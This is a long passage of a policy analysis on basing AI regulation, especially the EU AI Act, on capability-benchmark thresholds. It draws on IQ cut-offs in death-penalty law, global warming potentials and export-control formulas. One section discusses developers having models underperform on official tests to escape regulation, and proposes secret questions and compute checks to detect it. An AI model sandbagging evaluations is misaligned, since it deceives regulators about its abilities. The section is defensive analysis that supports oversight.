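| Exact model version and test date | Developers release different models under the same name |
| Reasoning effort | Astra's standard result ranges from 17.5% to 62.7% |
| Memory between steps | At maximum effort, Astra's result rises from 62.7% to 98.6% |
| Limits on tokens, time and cost | DeepSeek-R1 ran out of tokens before answering |
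| Tools and scaffold | A model that can run code can solve tasks that it would otherwise fail |
| Prompts, sampling settings and number of runs | Results vary with wording and chance |
| Safeguards on or off | A refusal can hide an ability |
| Scoring of cheating, refusals and unfinished answers | Sol's time horizon ranges from 11.3 to over 270 hours |

A model whose safeguards make it decline to write an attack program may still be able to write one. OpenAI addressed this problem in METR's test of Sol by giving METR access to both the final version and a "railfree" one. A regulator that wants to measure dangerous abilities would need similar access.

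The protocol also has to change as set-ups improve. Hobbhahn and colleagues say that the software for agent tests should not lag too far behind the state of the art. But each change can raise scores even when the models stay the same, as happened when OpenAI altered two settings for Sol. The regulator would therefore have to retest the reference model under the new protocol. Otherwise, newer models would appear to have improved relative to it merely because they were tested with better software.

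## Earlier laws that relied on unitless scores

American courts use IQ scores to help decide whether a state may execute a prisoner. Two environmental treaties convert different gases into a common measure, and US export rules have long ranked computers with a performance formula. In all three cases, lawmakers attached legal consequences to a number on a chosen scale, and that number's meaning or relevance later changed.

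### IQ scores and the death penalty

An IQ score compares a person's test result with those of a sample of the population, called the norm group. In simplified form,

IQ = 100 + 15 × (result − group average) / group standard deviation

A score of 70 is therefore two standard deviations below average. If scores follow a normal distribution, about 2.3% of people score lower. Scores are relative to the population at the time the publisher tested the norm group.

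In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the Supreme Court banned the execution of people with intellectual disability but largely left the definition to the states. Clinicians look for low intellectual functioning, difficulty coping with everyday life, and onset in childhood. Some states used an IQ of 70 as the cut-off for low intellectual functioning.

In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of Freddie Lee Hall, a prisoner with an IQ score of 71. Florida refused to consider any other evidence of disability unless he had a score of 70 or below. The Court ruled five to four that this was unconstitutional because it treated the score as conclusive and ignored the test's margin of error. The 95% confidence interval for a score of 71 is 66 to 76. Florida's statute referred only to two standard deviations below the mean, which the state's highest court had turned into a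 rigid cut-off of 70.

After *Hall*, courts must let a prisoner whose score is within the margin of error present other evidence, such as school records and testimony about daily life. Within the margin usually means a score of 75 or below. With a standard error of 2.5 points, someone whose true IQ is exactly 70 has a 50% chance of scoring above 70 but only about a 2% chance of scoring above 75. The wider margin protects far more people near the cutoff, but it also leads to more hearings for people who turn out not to be disabled.

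### The Flynn effect

IQ scores also drift. For most of the past century, Americans' average score on a given test rose by about three points per decade, a trend called the Flynn effect. Publishers respond by testing a new norm group every 10 to 15 years and resetting the average to 100, which makes a given score harder to reach.

If a publisher doesn't update an IQ test's norms for 15 years while the population gains 0.3 points a year, the average score rises to 104.5 and the share of people scoring below 70 falls from 2.3% to 1.1%. A legal cut-off of 70 would then protect about half as many people, although its wording hadn't changed. A new edition with updated norms reverses the effect at once. *Longitudinal IQ Trends in Children Diagnosed with Emotional Disturbance* found that children's scores fell substantially when they moved from an older edition to a newer one, while children who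 took the same edition again gained slightly.

The usual correction is

adjusted score = score − 0.3 × (years since the norm group was tested)

The American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities recommends adjusting IQ scores for the Flynn effect in diagnosis when a test's norms are old. Courts disagree about whether to do this. In *Ex parte Eric Dewayne Cathey* (2014), a trial judge had subtracted 5.4 points from a prisoner's score of 77 for the Flynn effect and another 5 for measurement error, which gave 66.6. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals rejected this. It allowed courts to consider the Flynn effect as a general reason to doubt an old score, but not to subtract points for it, and said it was better to retest the prisoner on a newer test. Flynn himself had testified that a competent psychologist would discard a score that was ten years out of date.

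Flynn (2009), in *The WAIS-III and WAIS-IV*, argued that courts should still adjust scores when the exact rate is uncertain, because leaving a score that is known to be inflated is the worst option. That argument is persuasive as long as the rate is roughly right. But Winter, Trudel and Kaufman (2024), in *Wait, Where’s the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*, found a much lower rate of only 1.2 points a decade in the newest edition of the main adult test. They analysed results from 186 people who took both the old and new editions, in varied order so that practice would not favour either one.

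For a score of 74 on 15-year-old norms, the usual correction gives 69.5 and the newer rate gives 72.2, so only the usual correction puts the score below 70. Winter and colleagues warn that their sample is small and that practice may have affected the results. They also describe research on more than 10,000 teenagers in which scores rose by about 3.5 points a decade among those with an IQ above 130 but fell by 4.9 among those below 70. If that pattern holds for adults, an average correction could adjust scores in the wrong direction for the people the law is concerned with.

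### Combining several scores

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Hamm v. Smith* (2026) concerned how to treat several scores near the line. Joseph Smith, a prisoner in Alabama, had taken five tests. WHEE's *Supreme Court narrowly spares ‘intellectually disabled’ murderer from execution* lists his scores as 75 in 1979 and 74 in 1982, when he was in school; 72 in 1998, the year of his conviction; 78 in 2014; and 74 in 2017. The parties and judges discussed several ways to combine such scores.

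| Method | Result for Smith |
|---|---|
| Lower end of the lowest score's error range | 69 |
| Median | 74 |
| Average | 74.6 |
| Highest score | 78 |

Another option is a composite score, which takes into account that few people do badly on every one of five tests. A low average is therefore rarer than a single low score, and the composite is further from 100 than the average. If all the tests count equally and each pair has the same correlation r, the formula for n tests is

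composite = 100 + (sum of scores − 100n) / √(n + n(n − 1)r)

Smith's scores add up to 373. If the correlation between his tests was 0.9, his composite would be 73.5. If it was 0.7, the composite would be 70.9, lower than any score he got. Winter and colleagues report a correlation of 0.92 between the two latest editions of the adult test, but people took those about four weeks apart. Smith's tests were spread over 38 years, so their correlation may well be lower. None of the experts in his case had calculated a composite.

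On 21 May 2026, the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding how courts should combine scores. The three liberal justices and Justices Kavanaugh and Barrett formed the majority, according to the Associated Press' *Supreme Court dismisses Alabama’s bid to execute inmate with borderline intellectual disability* (2026). The dismissal left in place a lower court's finding that Smith was intellectually disabled. The lower court had based that finding on his scores, expert testimony and evidence about his life.

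Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, wrote that the Court could not choose a method because nobody had tested the competing ones in the lower courts. She added that experts disagree about basic questions. Four dissenting justices wanted the Court to give guidance and thought it reasonable to use a composite, a median or an expert's judgement of where the scores cluster. Justice Alito warned that without clear rules, a prisoner's life would depend on which expert a judge believed.

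The justices disagreed about which scores to trust. Alito's dissent cites psychologists who think higher scores are more accurate, because tiredness, anxiety or deliberate failure can lower a score while nothing is likely to raise it. But in *Hall*, the U.S. Supreme Court had listed practice and lucky guessing among the reasons scores vary, and both can raise a score. The experts Sotomayor cites think that when all of a person's scores are far below average, the true score may be lower still.

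### How far the comparison with IQ goes

Capability scores also have measurement error, so a model just below a threshold may score above it on a repeat test, as Mistral Large would often have done under the EU proposal by Hobbhahn and colleagues. When the score is too close to call, a regulator can look at other evidence, as in *Hall*, such as the criteria in Annex XIII of the EU AI Act. Regulators could manage case-by-case decisions if only tens of models were involved. However, Smith's case took decades, and a developer usually needs to know before release which duties apply.

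AI has no good equivalent of an IQ test's norm group. For the latest adult IQ test, the publisher tested 2,020 people and matched them to the census by age, sex, ethnicity, education and region. There is no census of AI models, and a developer could change the average by releasing ten variants of one model.

AI scores also rise much faster than IQ scores. IQ scores rise by three points a decade, a fifth of a standard deviation, so norms from ten years ago are still usable with a correction. The best ECI score has recently risen by about 14 points a year, more than two thirds of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The argument for trusting the higher score is also weaker for AI. A developer that wants to avoid regulation may have its model underperform, just as a prisoner may underperform on an IQ test, but training on leaked questions can also raise a model's score well above its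 real ability.

### Ozone depletion and global warming potentials

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits substances that damage the ozone layer. To add up different substances, it multiplies the mass of each by its ozone depletion potential:

ozone depletion potential = ozone lost per kilogram of the substance / ozone lost per kilogram of CFC-11

CFC-11, a former refrigerant, is the reference substance for ozone depletion potential and has a value of 1. Climate treaties use a similar ratio with carbon dioxide as the reference. A gas's global warming potential is the warming that one kilogram of it causes over a fixed period, usually 100 years, divided by the warming that one kilogram of carbon dioxide causes over the same period.

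Unlike ECI scores, global warming potentials have a true zero, so "twice as much" is meaningful and a treaty can add them together. But they are still estimates. For example, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has revised the 100-year value for HFC-134a, a refrigerant common in car air conditioning, several times.

| IPCC report | Value for HFC-134a | Legal use |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1,300 | Kyoto Protocol, 2008–2012 |
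| 2007 | 1,430 | Kyoto Protocol, 2013–2020, and the Kigali Amendment |
| 2013 | 1,300 | Reporting under the Paris Agreement |
| 2021 | 1,530 | Not adopted automatically by any of these |

HFC-134a's value fell from 1,430 to 1,300 mainly because scientists lowered their estimate of how long the gas stays in the air from 14 years to 13.4 and raised their estimate of carbon dioxide's warming effect by about 5%. The higher carbon dioxide estimate lowered the values of all other gases too, just as a higher estimate for GPT-5 lowers the ECI of the models above it.

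The treaties handle such revisions differently. The Kyoto Protocol used values from a named IPCC report and allowed its members to revise them, but a revision could only apply to commitments adopted afterwards. A country therefore couldn't miss an existing target because of a new estimate. The rules for reporting under the Paris Agreement also name a report, the IPCC's fifth, and let countries agree on a later one. The Kigali Amendment of 2016, which added HFCs to the Montreal Protocol, lists the values in an annex, with HFC-134a at 1,430, although the IPCC had already published a lower figure. The parties can adjust the annex by a joint decision, without a new treaty.

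An outdated value matters less when the law requires a percentage cut. If a country uses only HFC-134a and must reduce its consumption to 15% of an earlier level, the global warming potential appears on both sides of the calculation and cancels out. The value matters only when the country switches between gases. Giving up one tonne of HFC-134a makes room for 2.1 tonnes of HFC-32, another refrigerant, under the Kigali values, but 1.9 tonnes under the 2013 values. A capability threshold has no baseline, so an error would not cancel out.

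Some of the Montreal Protocol's ozone-depletion values are much further from current science. The treaty gives halon-1211, used in fire extinguishers, a value of 3. The 2010 scientific assessment by the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme put it at 7.9. The difference lost most of its practical importance once countries banned production almost entirely, since a substance's value hardly matters when its limit is zero.

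For HFC-134a, the choice of period affects the global warming potential more than all the revisions do. In the 2013 report, its value is 3,710 when calculated over 20 years instead of 100 years. Scientists can't determine which period is right, because that depends on how much a government cares about near-term warming. Choosing benchmarks for a capability index is a similar decision, and readers can easily overlook it when the resulting number looks precise.

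Freezing a value works for gases because a gas does not change. A kilogram of HFC-134a made in 1995 has the same effect as one made today, so new research can improve the estimate of that effect but does not change the effect itself. Any laboratory can also obtain a pure sample of the gas or of the reference substance. An AI model, by contrast, may get a new version or better tools while keeping the same name, and the reference model's developer may have withdrawn it. Developers can also train a model to do well on a test. A gas's value kept in a treaty for 20 years may be wrong by 10% or 20%, while a benchmark frozen for that long would have stopped distinguishing the best models many years earlier.

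### Computer performance in export controls

From the early 1990s, the United States used composite theoretical performance to decide which computers needed an export licence. The measure had a unit, millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), but its value was partly a matter of convention because the formula adjusted for the length of the numbers a processor handled and gave extra processors a lower weight. For identical processors sharing a memory, the first counted in full and each additional one at 75%, so a machine with three processors of 1,000 MTOPS each had a rating of 2,500.

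The limits were strictest for military buyers in a group of countries that included China, India and Russia. The government kept raising them.

| Announced | Limit for military buyers | Limit for civilian buyers |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 MTOPS | 7,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
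| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The limit for military buyers rose 95-fold in a little over six years. A rating of 2,000 described the same theoretical speed in 2002 as in 1995, but a computer that fast had become less unusual. In 1999, Apple ran an advertisement that showed its Power Mac G4 desktop computer surrounded by tanks and boasted that the government classed it as a weapon.

The legal procedure could not keep up with the technology. A 1997 law required the president to report to Congress and wait 180 days before raising the level at which exporters had to notify the government of a sale. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days. Even so, the limit for military buyers rose almost sevenfold in the eleven months after February 2000.

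Raising the limits did not solve a deeper problem with the formula. In December 2000, the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, called the system ineffective. Buyers could link many computers that were individually below the limit and get the performance of one far above it. In April 2006, the government replaced the formula with adjusted peak performance, measured in weighted teraflops. (One teraflop is a trillion calculations per second.) The new formula was

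adjusted peak performance = sum of (weight × processor speed)

with a weight of 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and 0.3 for other processors. The initial limit was 0.75. A computer could reach it with 0.83 teraflops from vector processors or 2.5 teraflops from ordinary ones. The two formulas counted different operations, so there was no exact conversion between the old limits and the new. By October 2018, the new limit had risen to 29, almost 39 times its starting value.

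Exporters can also design products to fall just outside a formula's limits. In October 2022, the US government restricted AI chips that combined high processing performance with a connection speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the connection slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. A year later, the government removed connection speed from the test and added a measure of performance relative to chip size.

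These limits were more like training-compute thresholds than like a threshold on a capability score, because a manufacturer could calculate a computer's rating from its design before building it, and an official could check the calculation. Nobody can calculate a model's ECI from its specifications. A regulator that based a threshold on such a score would face the same pressure to keep raising the threshold, and would also have to replace the tests and check that a given score still meant the same thing.

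## How to write a capability threshold into law

A capability score gives developers less advance notice of their duties than a compute threshold does, so legislators may want to consider whether its advantages justify that drawback. If they do, legislators still have to decide who tests the model, who may change the threshold, and what happens when a score is too close to the threshold to be conclusive.

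### The case for a score threshold

The argument has three premises:

1. The law is meant to regulate models by what they can do.
2. Training compute is becoming a worse guide to what they can do.
3. Tests can measure it cheaply and reliably enough for legal use.

The first premise fits the EU AI Act well. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) describes the Act as regulating general-purpose models according to their capabilities, and Article 51 makes capability the formal test. A provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite having high-impact capabilities, so an opponent could object that the Act's real target is risk. But the Act defines systemic risk as specific to those capabilities. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also say that a provider can't get an exemption by pointing to safeguards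 it has added or plans to add. The guidelines aren't binding, but they show how the Commission will enforce the Act. The premise is harder to defend for a law like California's, which reserves its heavier duties for companies with large revenues.

Few people dispute the second premise, but a compute threshold may not need a close link to capability. Erben and colleagues argue that some mistakes are acceptable because the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. They suggest that the threshold could rise with the largest known training run, for example by staying at a tenth of its compute. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

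This is a good objection, but the Commission still needs to measure capability. Before it can designate a model below the threshold, it has to notice that the model is unusually capable. Erben and colleagues themselves propose catching false declarations by looking for models that perform surprisingly well for their declared compute. Both tasks require some kind of capability score, though not necessarily one with legal force.

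The third premise is the weakest. The tests can be cheap, but under the proposal by Hobbhahn and colleagues, ordinary noise would often have moved Mistral Large across the threshold. A defender can reply that compute figures are estimates too, since the Commission asks providers for only two significant figures and a description of their method, and that most models will be far enough from any threshold that a small error doesn't matter. But a developer can make its compute estimate more accurate by keeping better records, which wouldn't remove the part of a score's uncertainty that comes from the choice of tests.

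A simpler formula would be easier for a court to follow, but the line it drew between models would be just as fragile. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer one that puts every benchmark on a scale from 0 to 1 and takes a weighted average. The authority could set the weights itself or take them from PCA, which made them almost equal in the example. With equal weights and unadjusted percentages, GPT-4o averages 63.8% and Mistral Large 63.5%. Three more correct answers on GPQA Diamond would put Mistral Large ahead.

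### The case against

The main argument against a score threshold is that it creates legal uncertainty. People should be able to find out whether a duty applies to them before they act, but a developer learns a model's score only after training it, and the score can change later.

A compute threshold largely avoids the problem. According to Recital 112 of the Act (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*), training takes considerable planning and providers allocate compute in advance. The Commission therefore expects providers to estimate their compute before the main pre-training run starts. A provider whose estimate is above 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks.

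A developer could forecast its score instead. The Commission already accepts forecast benchmark results, for example from scaling analyses, when a provider argues that its model is not among the most advanced. But a forecast is least useful near the threshold. If it could be wrong by five points either way, a developer with a forecast of 158 would learn little about whether its model will reach 160.

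A better reply is that most of the duties don't need such early notice. Nobody can evaluate a finished model or report an incident involving it before it exists. Protection against theft does have to start early, and compute could trigger that duty while a score triggered the others. Erben and colleagues recommend a similar sequence for notifications: a first one three to four weeks before training, a fuller one after training and another once the model is final. (They also estimate that developers are usually sure of passing the threshold only one to three weeks before the final pre-training run, so their first date may be too early.)

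The existing law isn't very certain either. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the Act turns systemic risk into a flexible but uncertain legal category. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, notes that the standard is deliberately broad because the Commission expects it to evolve. A published index and threshold would be much clearer than "the most advanced models". They would be less clear than 10^25 FLOP, but a company below that number can still face designation.

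Scores also change after training, as GPT-5 mini's did. A law can deal with this by fixing a model's score on a stated date, using a named version of the index. The authority would reopen it only if the developer had supplied false information or changed the model. The Commission already treats successful challenges in roughly this way. A provider that has persuaded it to drop a classification must notify it again if the underlying facts change substantially or turn out to have been misleading. Drafters would need to state whether a score revised only because of new results for other models counts as a changed fact. It probably shouldn't, for the sake of legal certainty.

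### Five ways to draft the rule

The table compares the main options. The numbers are examples.

| Option | What the developer knows, and when | How it ages | Who updates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 160 on a frozen version of an index | The threshold in advance, its own score after training | Models saturate the tests, and more of them pass 160 each year | The authority adopts a new version and a new value |
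| "At least as capable as model X" | The reference model in advance, the result once both models have taken the same tests | X falls behind the frontier, and its developer may withdraw it | The authority names a new reference model |
| Within ten points of the best model | Nothing definite until it knows its competitors' scores | The threshold follows the frontier, but the meaning of ten points depends on the scale | The authority publishes the best score, and the rule can stay the same |
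| More than 10^25 FLOP, confirmed by a score | Its compute before training, its score afterwards | Efficient models slip under the filter, and the score ages like one of the options above | The authority adjusts the filter and the score threshold separately |
| A separate threshold for each danger | The thresholds in advance, its results after specialized tests | Each test ages at its own pace, and a new danger has no test | The authority, with specialists in each field |

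The first two options give developers the clearest target. They would fit the EU's definition only with regular updates, because the European Commission does not treat "high-impact capabilities" as a fixed level. The third option fits that definition best but is the hardest to plan for, since a competitor's release can move the threshold overnight. Comparing models on the day of notification would help, and the Commission says it will assess at that point whether a model is among the most advanced.

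The fourth option is close to what the EU already does, since a provider above 10^25 FLOP can use benchmark results to argue against the presumption. That argument is open-ended because the procedure lacks an agreed score and a value that the model has to stay below. If the law set both, the regulator could settle the question by calculating the model's score and comparing it with that value.

A regulator could keep the compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP as a filter and use the capability score to exempt models that are well behind the frontier. This could ease the pressure to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. More developers would have to run tests than under the higher threshold, but fewer highly capable models trained with modest compute would be missed. The filter would still miss a strong model below 10^25 FLOP, so the Commission would have to keep its power to designate models.

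Separate thresholds for each danger best suit laws about particular harms, such as cyberattacks. In the EU, they might fit more easily into Annex XIII, the list of criteria for designation, than into the general capability test. Article 52(4) allows the Commission to specify and update those criteria. Under Annex XIII, the Commission would decide each case, whereas a threshold under Article 51 could bind providers directly.

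### What the Commission may change

Article 51(3), in the consolidated text published by the European Commission, requires the Commission to amend the article's thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and to "supplement benchmarks and indicators" as technology develops. The Commission makes both changes through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under a power granted by the legislature.

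This wording seems broad enough for the Commission to raise the compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, or to name an index and a value that indicates high-impact capabilities. It is less clear whether the Commission could abolish the compute presumption, because a power to amend a threshold may not include a power to remove it. The Commission does not appear to have used its power to amend yet. Until it does, no benchmark score can trigger the duty to notify. According to the guidelines, only passing the compute threshold or modifying a covered model with enough compute can do so.

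The procedure is slow compared with AI progress. According to the European Commission's *Article 97* page, the Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the act and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Either institution can block the act within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. The act takes effect sooner only if both confirm that they won't object.

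At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, the best score rises by 3.5 points in three months and 7 in six. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updates every six months, but the objection period alone could take that long. The Commission's power runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either can also revoke the power at any time, although acts already in force remain valid.

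A delegated act could save time by specifying a procedure instead of a number. For example, it could set the threshold at the score of the tenth-best model on 1 January and 1 July each year. The Commission would then only have to publish the result. But someone would still have to choose the tests, and their choice could change which companies the law covers. If the act referred to the latest ECI, Epoch AI could change those companies' legal duties by revising its method. Naming a fixed version of the index would prevent that.

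In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk (2026) defends the Act's practice of leaving details that may change out of the main law. Uuk's example is the code of practice for general-purpose models, which nearly a thousand stakeholders helped to draft. The code is a good precedent for test protocols, which experts will have to revise often. It is a weaker precedent for the threshold itself, because the code is a voluntary way to show compliance, while a threshold decides who has to comply.

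### Deciding when the score is uncertain

Suppose the threshold is 160 and a model scores 158, with a 90% interval of 155 to 161. If the error follows a normal distribution, the ends of a 90% interval are 1.645 standard deviations from the middle, so

standard deviation = 3 / 1.645 = 1.82

The threshold of 160 is 2 points, or 1.10 standard deviations, above the model's score, so the chance that its true score is above the threshold is about 14%.

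Whether the law covers the model depends on who has the burden of proof. If the authority must be 95% sure that a model is above the threshold, the law covers only models that score at least 163. If the developer must be 95% sure that its model is below the threshold, the law exempts only models that score 157 or less. A third rule would use the score without its interval. The next table assumes the same uncertainty for every model.

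| Score | Chance of being above 160 | Authority must prove "above" | Score alone | Developer must prove "below" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 156 | 1% | exempt | exempt | exempt |
| 158 | 14% | exempt | exempt | covered |
| 162 | 86% | exempt | covered | covered |
| 164 | 99% | covered | covered | covered |

For a model scoring between 157 and 163, a range equal to about five months of frontier progress, the burden of proof can matter more than the score. The required level of confidence also matters. If the developer only had to be 80% sure, the model at 158 would be exempt.

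Lawmakers could derive the required confidence from the cost of each kind of mistake. If U is the cost of covering a model that is really below the threshold and M is the cost of missing one that is really above it, covering the model costs less on average when

chance of being above > U / (U + M)

If missing a model is ten times as harmful as covering one needlessly, the cut-off is 1/11, or 9%, and the law should cover the model at 158. If it is only three times as harmful, the cut-off is 25% and the model should be exempt. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but stating the ratio would at least make the policy choice visible.

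The burden of proof also affects how much testing developers do. A developer that must prove its model is below 160 has a reason to run more tests. If the model scored 158 and more tests halved the interval around that score, the chance of its being above 160 would drop to about 1% and it would be exempt. If the authority bears the burden, uncertainty helps the developer. A model at 164 with an interval of 161 to 167 is covered, but doubling the interval's width reduces the chance of its being above 160 to 86%, which is too low for the authority's 95% standard. The law would then need to require a minimum amount of testing. It would also have to fix the number of test runs in advance. Otherwise, a developer whose model was exactly at the threshold could run the tests three times and submit the lowest score, which would be below the threshold seven times out of eight if the errors were independent.

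In the EU, the burden of proof depends on training compute. Above 10^25 FLOP, the European Commission expects the provider to produce evidence against the presumption, and the provider's arguments must "manifestly" call it into question. Below that, the Commission has to make the case for designation. If the EU adopted the threshold in this example, a model that scores 158 might be covered if it took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train and exempt if it took 8 × 10^24. Neither the guidelines nor the procedure on the Commission's *Article 52* page specifies how sure either side has to be.

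Even a provider with a borderline model has to comply while its appeal is pending. If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, the stricter rules apply from the moment the model met the condition, but if it accepts them, the provider is released only from the date it learns of the decision. This discourages weak appeals but burdens providers whose appeals succeed. For scores near the threshold, an authority could also consider other evidence, as American courts have had to do with IQ scores since *Hall v. Florida*.

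### A reason to score low

Developers normally want high benchmark scores to attract customers. A legal threshold gives developers near it a reason to want lower scores. Hobbhahn and colleagues distinguish two ways to get them: making the model itself worse, either in general or on a particular test, and testing a capable model in a way that doesn't show its full ability.

A developer could cheat a capability threshold with a model that does badly only on the official tests. Releasing a model that is weaker in general to avoid the stricter rules isn't really cheating, because customers get the weaker model too and there is less to regulate. Screening steps make cheating easier. In the EU proposal, a score below 65% on MMLU-Pro ends the assessment. A model that could score 80% would have to miss only one in five of the questions it could answer correctly to score 64%, and the authority would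 never see its other results.

Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest banning training on the test questions, whether to lower a score or to raise it, and relying on statistical analysis and whistleblowers to detect violations. The authority could also keep some questions secret. If a model did much worse on the public questions than on equally hard secret ones, that would suggest deliberate underperformance, while the opposite pattern would suggest a leak. They also propose detailed instructions for each test to leave less room for a poor set-up, but expect this to work better for question-and-answer tests than for tests of agents, where developers make more choices.

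Fear of embarrassment discourages companies from submitting low scores only if customers see the same results as the regulator. A company could submit a weak official score and advertise its model with different benchmarks or a better set-up. As a simple safeguard, the law could let the regulator use any higher result the company has published for the same test.

The authority could also check a model's score against its training compute. Erben and colleagues propose investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, and the same comparison can identify models that score unusually low. A model that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train but scores like one that took 10^24 is either a failure or badly tested. The authority couldn't tell which from the score alone, but it would know which model to investigate. This is another reason to keep collecting compute figures even if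 a score becomes the main test.

### Moving to a new version

A new threshold needs a starting date and a rule for models already in use. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of models released before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply, while providers of newer models had to comply at once. A change of index would probably need less time, because it would change the list of covered models but not the duties.

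When an authority replaces one version of an index with another, it should publish a conversion table. Suppose the legal threshold is 160 on the old version, which corresponds to 148 on the new one, with an uncertainty interval of 146 to 150. The authority would have to adopt a single number, such as 148, as the new threshold. Otherwise developers could dispute the conversion in every borderline case. The table should also give the range of scores for which the conversion is reliable, and list the models used to calculate it and their results on both versions so that outsiders can check it.

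The law could apply the new version only to models notified after a certain date, much as revised warming values under the Kyoto Protocol applied only to later commitments. Older models would keep their recorded scores. If developers could use either version during a transition period, those near the threshold would choose the one that gave the lower score.

Drafters also need to decide how a model leaves the stricter rules when the threshold rises. Under Article 52, providers of designated models can ask for a reassessment after six months if they have new reasons. The article has no equivalent procedure for models that qualified through their capabilities and were later overtaken. The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk. Adding each model's score, index version and test date to that list would make it much easier to see which models were covered and why.

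### Scoring a modified model again

A law with a capability threshold would have to specify when a provider must retest a model, because a model can change a great deal after its first test. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of its main pre-training run as part of the same model. This works well for compute, because the provider can keep a running total and notify the Commission when it passes 10^25 floating-point operations. A provider can't track a capability score by adding to a total, and a small amount of extra training might raise a model's score from 156 to 163, past a threshold of 160.

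The rule is different when another company modifies the model. That company becomes the provider of a new model if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough indicator is whether the modification uses more than one third of the original training compute, which is 2 × 10^25 FLOP for a model trained with 6 × 10^25. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit for a model with systemic risk is one third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, one sixth of the limit in the example.

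The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach one third of the original model's training compute. This protects small companies, but the indicator will miss changes that use little compute and have large effects. Improvements after pre-training can help as much as training the original model with several times the compute. A score threshold would catch some of these changes, but only if somebody tests the modified model. Requiring a full test after every minor adjustment would be a heavy burden for the many companies that adapt open-weight models.

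*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to judge how much a model has changed. One is to test both versions and compare their ability profiles or their answers to individual questions. The other is to predict the change from the kind of modification and the amount of compute and data used, which is faster but less direct. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave the threshold for a "new" model to policymakers, and they doubt that developers will soon be able to guarantee, before training a model further, how much its behaviour will change.

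Comparing individual answers can reveal changes that a total score hides. Suppose two versions of a model each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. If they miss entirely different questions, their results differ on 600 questions. The new version might have become much better at chemistry and worse at history. A law concerned with chemical weapons would need a way to detect that change, even if the general score was still 158.

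Small changes in the score itself are hard to detect. If each version's score has a 90% interval of 3 points either way and the errors are independent, the interval for the difference between them is

√(3² + 3²) = 4.2 points either way

An apparent gain of three points could therefore be noise. Giving both versions the same questions under the same conditions would cancel some of the error. A regulator could require a short comparison of this kind, on a fixed set of questions, after any substantial modification, and a full test only if the new version does clearly better or comes close to the threshold. Some of the questions would have to cover the dangers the law is meant to address, and some would have to be secret, since the developer still has a reason to keep the result low.
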